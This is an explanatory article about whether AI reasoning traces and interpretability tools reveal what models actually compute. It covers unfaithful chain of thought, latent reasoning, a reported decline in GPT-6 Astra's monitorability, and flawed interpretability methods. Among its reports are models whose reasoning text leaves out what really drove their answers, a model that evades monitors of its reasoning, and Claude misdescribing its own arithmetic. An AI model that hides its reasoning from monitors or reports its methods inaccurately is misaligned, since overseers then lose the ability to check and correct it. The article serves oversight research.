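| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw reasoning traces accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw none, and they accepted more of the right ones. Their judgments were correct 60.4% of the time, compared with 53.8% without traces. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. Nor do they support Kambhampati and colleagues, who cite the study as evidence that people who see a trace become more likely to accept wrong answers.

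Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Since half the answers were wrong, this is 54.0 / (54.0 + 75.0) = 41.9% with traces and 54.2 / (54.2 + 60.4) = 47.3% without them. Traces helped slightly by this measure too.

The study is too small to support firm conclusions about the other differences. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so chance could produce gaps of up to about 14 points between groups, and more if some people accept nearly everything. The 14.6-point rise for right answers barely exceeds that. The apparent benefit of showing arguments on both sides, a 7.3-point drop in wrong answers accepted, is well within that range.

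The study does offer a better reason for caution. When participants said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they said it had not helped, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. Feeling that they understood therefore went with accepting the answer, but not with judging it more accurately. The feeling may not have caused the acceptance, because people who already believed an answer may have been more inclined to call its trace helpful.

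Participants rated the one-sided arguments helpful most often, 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for R1's traces. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote those arguments after R1 had answered, so they couldn't have been a record of how R1 reached its answers.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning contained errors. Higher trust was associated with finding fewer of those errors. People do much better when they can check the answer themselves. In a small test in *ReTrace* (2025), readers of raw traces judged 17 of 18 answers correctly, but the questions were easy and had clear answers.

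### Why some written steps have to matter

Reading a model's reasoning can still be useful. Korbak and colleagues point out that a transformer can pass information from its later layers back to earlier ones only through the tokens it writes. They argue that a model therefore has to write out some of its reasoning when a task is hard enough.

Two experiments described earlier fit the argument. Puduppully and colleagues' models needed useful intermediate results in their traces to solve long arithmetic problems. In Brauer and colleagues' experiment with systems of equations, each intermediate value appeared in the model's activations just before it wrote the value down, which is expected if the model was working step by step rather than justifying an answer it already had.

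However, this argument applies only to steps that don't fit within the layers. Claude Opus 4.5 could answer most of Greenblatt's four-step questions without written reasoning once the prompt supplied the facts. A trace for such a problem might be accurate, but the model can answer without it.

The argument also doesn't require the text to be in plain English. A model could use "vantage" to carry an intermediate result as easily as "record", provided that it writes and reads the word consistently. For now, though, models seem to have limited ability to change their reasoning at will. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents this limitation as reassuring for people who rely on reading the text.

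### Readable text that leaves out the cause

A model's reasoning trace can be written in clear English and still give the wrong account of how the model reached its answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a note that a professor favours C, and the model answers C after a page of algebra that never mentions the professor. Each line may be legible and even valid, but a reader can't tell from the trace alone whether the note influenced the answer. A researcher can test this by removing the note and asking the question many times. If the model now usually answers B, the note influenced the original answer and the trace omitted a cause.

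Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, found that models' answers are not always faithful to their reasoning text. Kambhampati and colleagues remark that the result surprised people only because they had assumed a close connection between the two. Outcome-based training gives no direct reason to expect one, because it rewards the answer. A trace that omits the professor's note gets the same reward as one that mentions it. DeepSeek's language reward doesn't change this, because a misleading trace written entirely in English still gets the full language reward.

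Whether a model uses its written reasoning also varies by task. In Lanham and colleagues' tests with dots, the reasoning clearly helped on algebra problems, but on the other seven tasks the model could have reached most of its answers without it.

A model can also produce a correct trace and then give a wrong answer. In question-answering experiments, Bhambri and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on correct traces followed by correct answers. On CoTemp, as many as 51.8% of the trained model's responses still contained a correct trace followed by a wrong answer. Checking only the traces would not have revealed these errors.

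## Models that reason in vectors instead of words

The reasoning text of o3 is odd, but it is still made of words. In *latent reasoning*, a model carries part of its reasoning from step to step as vectors and never writes that part down. People need a tool such as the logit lens to read the vectors. The two designs that have received the most attention are Coconut, which replaces written reasoning steps with vectors, and recurrent depth, which adds computation before each token and can leave the written reasoning in place.

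### Feeding the last hidden state back in

An ordinary language model ends each pass with a hidden state h, the output of its last layer at the current position. It uses h to pick a token w, whose embedding E(w) is its next input. Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, cut out the token:

- ordinary model: next input = E(w)
- Coconut: next input = h

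A marker starts the latent reasoning. After a fixed number of steps, often six, another marker ends it and the model writes its answer. These steps lengthen the chain of sequential computation, as written tokens do but filler dots do not. Each step can also pass on much more information than a written token. GPT-2 Small, which Hao and colleagues used, chooses from about 50,000 tokens, so each token carries less than 16 bits. Its hidden state has 768 numbers, which could in principle represent several possible next steps at once.

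Coconut starts training as a model that writes out its reasoning. Over several stages, training replaces the written steps with vectors until no written steps remain. The loss covers only the remaining text and the answer, so nothing in training specifies what the vectors should represent.

Coconut's best result was on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented words. Each puzzle lists statements such as "every kerpus is a yumpus", many of which lead nowhere, and asks which category someone belongs to. Coconut solved 97.0% of them, compared with 77.5% for a model that wrote out its reasoning and 76.7% for one that answered immediately. On school arithmetic, Coconut solved 34.1% of the problems, while the model that wrote out its reasoning solved 42.9% and the one that answered immediately solved 16.5%. Hao and colleagues looked at how the vectors ranked the possible next steps in the puzzles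 and suggested that the model was following several paths at once.

CODI, a design that Shen and colleagues published in 2025, trains one model to reason both in text and in vectors. The training pushes the two kinds of reasoning towards the same hidden state at a key token. CODI scored 43.7% on the arithmetic problems with GPT-2 Small, about the same as written reasoning, and 55.6% with the larger Llama-3.2-1B, six points below written reasoning.

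### Running the same layers repeatedly

Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model from three groups of layers. P turns the text into vectors e, R is a block that runs r times, and C turns the result into a prediction:

e = P(text)

s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, 2, …, r

next token = C(s_r)

An old method for finding square roots has the same form. To find the square root of 9, you start with s = 1 and repeatedly replace s with (s + 9/s)/2. The first four results are 5, 3.4, 3.02 and 3.0001. Each round applies the same rule to the original number and the latest estimate, just as R receives both e and sᵢ₋₁.

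The model has two layers in P, four in R and two in C. When R repeats 32 times, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, but the model stores weights for only eight. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of repeats at random during training so that users could choose the number after training. The model has 3.5 billion parameters, and more repeats improved its scores on reasoning tests, up to the amount of computation a 50-billion-parameter model would use. Scores on school mathematics kept improving with extra repeats after scores on easier question answering had stopped improving.

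Later looped models did better. In 2025 ByteDance reported that its Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion on many tests. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Repeating layers takes about as much computation as running the same number of new layers, so savings like these must come from a smaller model or fewer passes.

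A looped model repeats its block before every token, including the tokens of any reasoning trace it writes. The repeats let it do more computation between written words, so it may need fewer of them. Kahn also writes that a looped model produces no words except its final answer, but that describes Coconut better than recurrent depth.

### Do the models need their latent steps?

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (April 2026), Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested Coconut and CODI, each built on both GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. Their models normally used six vectors to reason. The researchers cut the reasoning short after zero to five vectors by inserting the marker that ends it, then checked whether the answer changed.

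On ProsQA and a similar logic dataset, PrOntoQA, models that reason in vectors settled on their answers after at most 4% of the vectors on average, and in most cases after less than 1%. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it. Coconut therefore didn't need to search through several paths in its vectors to reach its answers, although it might still search while it reads the question.

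This leaves Coconut's high score on ProsQA to explain. The models that answered immediately had never seen the worked solutions that Coconut learned from, and some Coconut models also made more passes through the data. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained single models that could answer in any of three ways, so that all three had the same training. The table shows their results for Coconut with GPT-2 Small:

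| How the model answers | ProsQA, separate models | ProsQA, one model | Arithmetic, separate models | Arithmetic, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 76.0% | 94.2% | 16.8% | 22.4% |
| After written reasoning | 74.2% | 88.2% | 41.6% | 41.3% |
| After six vectors | 98.0% | 94.2% | 33.1% | 22.1% |

With equal training, the model solved 94.2% of the ProsQA puzzles whether or not it used the vectors. For the other combinations of design and model, using the vectors changed the results by at most 0.4 points on both logic datasets. Most of Coconut's advantage therefore came from what it learned in training. Swapped traces may also have helped the maze solvers by giving them practice during training.

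On arithmetic, by contrast, the separately trained Coconut model needed 69% of its vectors on average before its answer settled, so it did use them. In the model with three ways of answering, the vectors no longer helped, and accuracy after six vectors was 11 points lower than in the separate model. Training on all three at once apparently weakened the latent reasoning, which makes the combined model a poor test of what vectors can contribute to arithmetic. For CODI with Llama, results also conflict: Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that vectors lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, but Cywiński and colleagues had found a gain of 4.9 points in the same kind of test in 2025. Both figures are far from the gap of nearly 25 points between the separately trained models.

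### Decoding the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe used only the arithmetic problems to study what the vectors hold, because the models need the vectors for those problems. They applied the logit lens to each vector and kept the ten highest-ranked tokens. The lens suits these vectors better than it suits tuned prompts, because each vector comes from the last layer.

In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes over a crossword and 5 over a sudoku, and the question is how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take her. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Coconut with GPT-2 Small answered correctly, and its vectors gave:

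| Position | Relevant tokens near the top | Matching step |
|---|---|---|
| Vector 1 | 3, 10 | numbers for the crosswords |
| Vector 2 | 30 | 10 × 3 |
| Vector 3 | none | |
| Vector 4 | 5, 8 | numbers for the sudokus |
| Vector 5 | 40 | 5 × 8 |
| Vector 6 | 30 | earlier result again |
| Next output | 70 | 30 + 40 |

A program searched for such patterns. It started from the answer, looked at earlier positions for the numbers that the last step combines, and worked backwards through the other steps in the same way. It counted a solution as found only if every step appeared, in an order in which the calculation could be done. The lens rarely showed plus or times signs, so the search ignored them.

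When the search could take numbers directly from the question, it found a valid solution for 93% of correct answers from Coconut with GPT-2 Small and for 65% to 71% of those from the other three models. If every number had to appear in the vectors, the rate fell to 65% for Coconut with GPT-2 Small and to between 8% and 17% for the others, which mostly stored intermediate results and not the numbers used to compute them.

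Taking numbers from the question makes the search considerably easier to pass. A correctly answered one-step problem passes almost automatically, and a two-step problem may need only one intermediate result. But chance matches don't explain the rates. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five solutions borrowed from other problems of the same length, they found one of them in at most 8% of cases in any model.

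For wrong answers, the search found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time, usually alongside an incorrect solution that was more strongly present. These rates are not directly comparable with those for correct answers, because the search first requires the right answer to be among the top ten tokens at the position where the model answers. This is always the case when the model is right, but it was the case for only 46.5% to 56.0% of wrong answers. Of the wrong answers that passed this check, somewhere between 43% and 77% contained a complete solution. Comparing the overall rates therefore exaggerates how much rarer the intermediate steps are in wrong answers.

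### Decoding without a known solution

A monitor would not usually have the solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed another method, which takes the highest-ranked whole number in each vector as the result of a step and lists the calculations that could have produced it. In Carmen's problem, 40 could be 5 × 8 or 30 + 10. To decide, the method changes a number in the question. If Carmen solves 9 sudokus instead of 8, the number in the same vector should change to 45 if the step was 5 × 8, but stay at 40 if it was 30 + 10. The method tries three such changes for each step and connects the confirmed steps into a full solution.

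On 460 problems chosen to suit it, the method recovered a full solution for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut with GPT-2 Small if only one of the three changes had to give the predicted result, and for 67% if all three did. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps when it goes wrong. Part of the gap could also come from the method, which assumes that the model solves the altered problem in the same way as the original. That assumption may not hold for problems the model gets wrong.

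Changing the question shows that a vector holds the result of a particular sum, but not that the answer depends on that vector. Cywiński and colleagues tested this for CODI by replacing the stored values, and confirmed that the model's answers depend on its intermediate results.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that their models may be easy to decode because they learned from written solutions. Latent reasoning that develops during pretraining might look nothing like words. Scale may matter too. Moving Coconut from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lowered the share of solutions the method could confirm by up to 49 percentage points, though CODI's rate hardly changed. In 2026 Liang and Pan found that CODI stores the intermediate results of short calculations but leaves out the middle ones in longer calculations.

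Results for recurrent depth are less encouraging. Geiping and colleagues plotted their model's hidden states over successive repeats and found distinctive geometric paths, but we can't tell from a path what the model is calculating. Lu and colleagues (2025) adapted the logit lens to the same model and found evidence against two natural interpretations: that the repeats gradually refine an answer, as in the square-root method, and that they work through steps like those in a written trace. The lens also became less informative with more repeats. The repeats still do something useful, since they improve the answers.

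### The report about GPT-6 Astra

Latent reasoning became a public controversy in September 2026 after The Information cited an anonymous source who said that GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth. OpenAI released the model two days later. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes the reaction. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people can't read. Ryan Greenblatt, who ran the filler experiments with recent models, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

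Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move "potentially reckless". He pointed out to Kahn that investigators had relied on reasoning traces to work out how several OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about being able to monitor reasoning traces. He wrote that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence, and he promised to share more details of its architecture later.

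Depth means the longest chain of computation before the model has to produce a token. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, but if it is 100 layers, Astra could run at most about 200 layers per token. A task that needs a much longer chain would still require the model to write out intermediate steps. For comparison, Geiping and colleagues' model can go from 8 layers to 132 by looping alone.

Pachocki's figure therefore makes it implausible that Astra does all its reasoning in vectors. It is weaker evidence of how much Astra can do without writing, because a better-trained model can get more out of the same number of layers. It also doesn't show how often Astra repeats its block, because the comparison is with GPT-4, not with a version of Astra without loops.

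### How Astra's reasoning text changed

Astra writes reasoning text in ordinary language. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, lists a decline in *monitorability* from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol among the most important safety findings. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing.

In the main tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra performed a task and a monitor model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The score combines the share of cases with the behavior in question that the monitor flagged and the share of cases without it that the monitor cleared, so a monitor that flags everything gets no credit.

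With only the reasoning text, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter traces, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs and are more often empty or nearly so. The gap mostly closed for longer traces but remained in two tests, one about destructive actions and one in which a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions without appearing in its stated reasons. With only the actions and final answers, the monitor did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra more often disclosed in its answers that it had used a hint.

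OpenAI also tested Astra with its written reasoning turned off. Astra could do many more tasks this way than earlier models, including tasks where it had to give a number immediately, with no room to reason in the answer. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that Astra's time horizon without written reasoning may be about ten times longer than before. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. When a model can do longer tasks without writing out its reasoning, a monitor has less to read, even if what the model does write is clear and accurate.

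Astra also has more control over its reasoning text. OpenAI gave models problems and told them how to write their reasoning, such as by avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. For reasoning traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. This result weakens the reassurance OpenAI took from earlier models' inability to control their reasoning.

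In one example, Astra had to name the official known by a certain nickname, but was instructed to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the right answer. The text is legible but has no apparent connection to the answer. The model probably recalled the name directly, so it had little need for written steps.

The decline seems to have continued with the next version. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning text in some tests.

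### The dispute over the cause

Pachocki expects reasoning text to become harder to monitor, but for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka also doubts that looping is the cause. His *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) explains the design in detail. The introduction to a Chinese translation, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, summarises his argument that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and goes back over its work less, so its traces are shorter. Within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna needed 80% more tokens than Sol to reach a similar level of performance, and nobody took this to mean that Sol was hiding its reasoning.

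That plausibly explains some of the shortening, but not everything in OpenAI's tests. In two of them, Astra was harder to monitor even when its traces were as long as Sol's. It also doesn't explain why Astra can do so much more with no written reasoning. The extra depth of a looped model could explain that, but so could better training in any model.

In its system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning text, which happened mainly during reinforcement learning. OpenAI does not make the same claim about the shorter traces or the ability to work without writing. It reports that this ability is correlated with the increase in control, so the two may share a cause.

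*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a later OpenAI study (Pachocki et al., 2026), gives both sides some support. It finds that models reason better without written steps when their base models have lower *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. This fits the view that progress in general makes models harder to monitor. But the study also finds that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning text.

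draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, argues along similar lines that lower perplexity reliably increases what models can do without writing, and that looping can add to the effect. If so, asking whether capability or architecture caused the decline presents a false choice. The more useful question is how much each contributed. To find out, OpenAI could train a looped model and an ordinary one to the same perplexity, give both the same reinforcement learning, and compare what they can do without writing. Outsiders can't run this comparison for Astra without knowing its architecture.

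The trend may not be limited to OpenAI. In early December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in models it tested before release. A similar decline in models without loops would be good evidence that the decline doesn't require looping.

Some critics would object to Astra's design whatever the answer. Several told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it much further. OpenAI chose to limit Astra to twice GPT-4's depth, and nothing in the design enforces that limit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, made this point to Pachocki directly and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with detailed technical specifications.

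Both men and Greenblatt had signed the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues called for preserving readable reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also asked developers to report how monitorable their models are, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. OpenAI did publish the decline in Astra's monitorability, but it has published much less about the architecture, the part that other companies might copy.

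## Readable explanations that do not match the computation

When GPT-6 Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and then named the right official, the text clearly did not explain how it had found the name. A wrong explanation is harder to catch when it fits the answer. Researchers have found such explanations with several methods, some of which give convincing results even for networks that have learned nothing.

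### Heat maps from random networks

A *saliency map* colours each pixel of an image by how much it seems to matter to a classifier's decision. The simplest maps use the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the score S for a class would change if pixel x became slightly brighter. Other methods modify the gradient to make the map cleaner. For example, guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through each ReLU. If a network labels a photograph "junco" and the map highlights the bird, people tend to conclude that the network based its decision on the bird.

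Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. They took Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random ones, block by block from the output down, until all of them were random. The gradient maps changed, as did the maps from GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer. The maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same however much of the network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no neural network.

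Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave mixed results. The bird was still visible after several blocks were random, although the signs of the values no longer matched the original map. A row of five pixels shows how this can happen:

| | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0, 0, 9, 8, 0 | 0, 0, 9, 8, 0 |
| Gradient | 2, −1, 3, −2, 1 | −1, 3, −2, 4, −3 |
| Product | 0, 0, 27, −16, 0 | 0, 0, −18, 32, 0 |

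The gradients have nothing in common, but both maps highlight the third and fourth pixels because the maps get their shape from the picture, where the other pixels are zero.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer.

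*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this. Its experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the right object for a network trained on the task and several objects for a random network. In a photograph of a single bird, there is little else for any map to highlight, so good and bad methods can look alike. The original test therefore shows that people can't rely on these maps for ordinary photographs, but it doesn't rule out that the method sometimes reflects what the network has learned.

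### Readable features in random language models

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In one version of the copies, each weight matrix was noise with the same mean and variance as the original.

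Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model describe what activated each one. A model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model in the study, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a fresh random vector for each word, so even two occurrences of "the" had unrelated vectors. Scores for this control were close to chance. The test can therefore detect a lack of structure, but it can't distinguish structure that the model learned from structure already present in the text.

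Features in the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which made them easy to describe. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The average score does not reflect this difference because describing a complex feature counts no more than describing a simple one.

Other results limit the finding. In the smallest models in the study, random versions scored lower than trained ones, and Anthropic had found a clear difference for its one-layer model in 2023. In models that play chess, sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A contributor to the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them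 partly to the automatic scoring. Heap and colleagues' result is about the scores, which many researchers had treated as evidence that the features were real. They don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

### Quantities that a network holds but does not pass on

A trained network can also contain exactly the quantities that an explanation predicts and still get its answer another way. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The input is a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counting from zero on the right. The answer is

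⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 523, B = 7 and D = 2, the steps are:

- B^D = 7² = 49
- N / B^D = 523 / 49 ≈ 10.67
- rounded down, 10
- 10 mod 7 = 3

This is correct because 523 in base 7 is 1345, and the digit in position 2 is 3. Three ten-layer networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases that were absent from their training data.

Darade and Thorat then trained linear probes to read each intermediate value from the activations. At the token that gives D, the probes explained nearly all the variation in B^D and 96% of the variation in the quotient, before and after rounding. The final answer was readable late in the network, at the output positions. From these results alone, a reader would probably conclude that the network follows the formula.

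One warning sign was that probes could recover much of this from the networks before training, in some cases nearly as well as afterwards. A simple regression on N, B and D did much worse, explaining only 25% of the variation in B^D and 50% in the quotient. The random layers had evidently turned the inputs into a form from which a probe could recover the intermediate values.

To find out what the output positions took from the D token, Darade and Thorat replaced what those positions read from it with the corresponding values from another problem. The second problem differed in only one of the three inputs and had a different answer. If the D token passes on the quotient, changing N or B should change the answer too. For example, with N = 100 instead of 523, the quotient is about 2.04 and the answer is 2. The replacement was made in every layer, using problems that the networks had solved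 correctly:

| Input that differed | Kept the original answer | Gave the other problem's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions therefore take only the digit position from this token, although the quotient is also available there. Most of this transfer happens in the early layers. Blocking the connection in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, but blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to about 35%.

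A transformer applies the same weights at every position. Darade and Thorat suggest that weights that help the output positions combine the inputs may therefore produce similar quantities elsewhere as a side effect, which might explain why the network holds a quotient that it doesn't pass on.

The experiment does not fully support the paper's title, because Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens at the output positions, where the network might compute the quotient. They found a reduced network that kept about a fifth of the possible attention connections and was still 93.4% accurate. In it, information about N, B and D travelled mostly separately until it reached the output, so it is unlikely that the main route combines them earlier.

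### Claude's account of 36 + 59

Language models can also describe their own methods. In 2025, Anthropic traced which internal features influenced which others as Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "36 + 59", and found two parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers of roughly the right size feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for a sum near 92. The other path handles only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

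Only the two paths together give the answer. The number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate of 92 is 95, so the answer is 95. The estimate can be wrong by almost 5 in either direction without changing the result.

When Anthropic asked Claude how it had found the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The description is readable and every step is valid, but it does not match what the model did. The model does combine the 6 and the 9 to get the final 5, but in Anthropic's account, the tens digit comes from the estimate, not from a carried 1.

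According to Anthropic, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add separately, by developing whatever weights made its predictions more accurate. This process does not require the explanation to match the method. The model wrote its explanation after the answer, so it could not have used those written steps to get 95.

Anthropic supported its account with an example from very different text, a list of academic citations. The last-digit feature was active just before the model predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, where the final digits 9 and 6 again give a final 5. When Anthropic replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from 9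 + 9 = 18.

This is good evidence that the last-digit path exists and that the model uses it in more than one setting. The evidence against carrying is less direct. Anthropic's method finds only part of what happens inside the model, so some carrying might occur alongside the two paths. The example also covers only one sum in a model that is now old, and doesn't show how often models describe their methods wrongly.

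### Layers with named concepts

One response to these problems is to build the explanation into the network. Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed networks with a layer in which each neuron stands for a concept that people have chosen. In one example, the first part of the network, g, takes an X-ray x and gives scores for concepts such as bone spurs. The second part, f, uses only these scores to predict how severe the patient's arthritis is:

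ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

A doctor can check the scores, correct a wrong one and see how the prediction changes. Koh and colleagues found that these models made about as few errors as ordinary networks, so the readable layer seemed to reduce accuracy very little.

Part of the reason is that a score can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose the network gives a score of 0.95 to knees with bone spurs and severe arthritis, and 0.85 to knees with bone spurs and mild arthritis. Both scores round to 1, so the doctor reads "bone spurs" in each case, and the concept predictions are perfectly accurate. But f can tell the two groups apart. Researchers call this *leakage*. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

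I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here c is the concept's yes-or-no value, ĉ is the score, y is the correct answer, and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If half the knees with bone spurs are severe, knowing only that there are spurs leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about severity. Knowing the score as well removes that uncertainty, so the leakage for these knees is 1 bit.

Leakage can also make corrections misleading. If a doctor replaces a score of 0.4 with 1 to indicate bone spurs, f may treat the 1 as a sign of severe arthritis, because in training the highest scores went with severe cases.

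If developers train both parts of the network together, training directly rewards such a code. But Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when the concept layer was trained first, without the final task. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) illustrates this with handwritten digits, where the task is to tell odd from even and the model has only two concepts. Suppose these are "is a 3" and "is a 4". A 7 is neither, so the yes-or-no labels don't help identify it. But the model's scores for it may still reflect how much its shape resembles each digit, and a classifier can use those differences to recognise a 7. Accuracy was high even though the two concepts carry almost no information about whether a digit is odd or even.

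A concept score should depend on the relevant part of the image, so a wing-colour score should depend on the wing. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) used saliency maps to see which parts of an image affected each concept's score, and found that these did not correspond to anything meaningful. This is weaker evidence than the experiments on leakage because saliency maps can be unreliable, but a concept score can clearly be accurate for the wrong reasons.

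The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before f receives it. This stops the leakage in the X-ray example, but it also removes any useful information carried by the exact scores. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar and colleagues (2025) instead aim to train each concept's representation to contain the information about that concept and nothing else. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control* uses decision trees to find where leakage occurs and limit it.

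*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage is a mistake, because lists of concepts are usually incomplete and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. In experiments with photographs of birds and only 22 concepts, a model with very little leakage identified the species correctly 47.61% of the time. A second model, which also had 500 unnamed neurons, did so 73.31% of the time. The two models recognised the named concepts almost equally well, scoring 93.90 and 93.65 out of 100, so checking the concepts would not have revealed the difference in how well they identified species.

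Espinosa Zarlenga trained the second model with an additional loss. During training, the true concept values replace the predicted ones, and the model has to identify the species from those values and the unnamed neurons. This teaches it to respond properly when someone corrects a concept, which standard training of such models often fails to do. The resulting model is more accurate, and people can still correct it.

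The second model is less convincing as an interpretable model. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights that each model used for each species. On average, 4.31 were the same in both models, about as many as in two training runs of the low-leakage model. But the second model's advantage of nearly 26 points must come mostly from its unnamed neurons, whose weights could be small individually and still have a large effect together. A list of the top five concepts would leave this effect out. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that any explanation is partial when the list of concepts is incomplete. That isn't quite right for a model without leakage, because it predicts from the concepts alone, even if it is often wrong.

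### Comparing a reading with a random network

These cases suggest testing any interpretation of a network by comparing it with an interpretation of a random network, intervening on the component it describes, and using it to predict what happens on new inputs. A wrong interpretation can still pass any one of these tests.

The comparison with a random network usually takes the least work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Similarly, the paper shows that a probe could use the activations of a language model with random weights to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative with better than chance accuracy.

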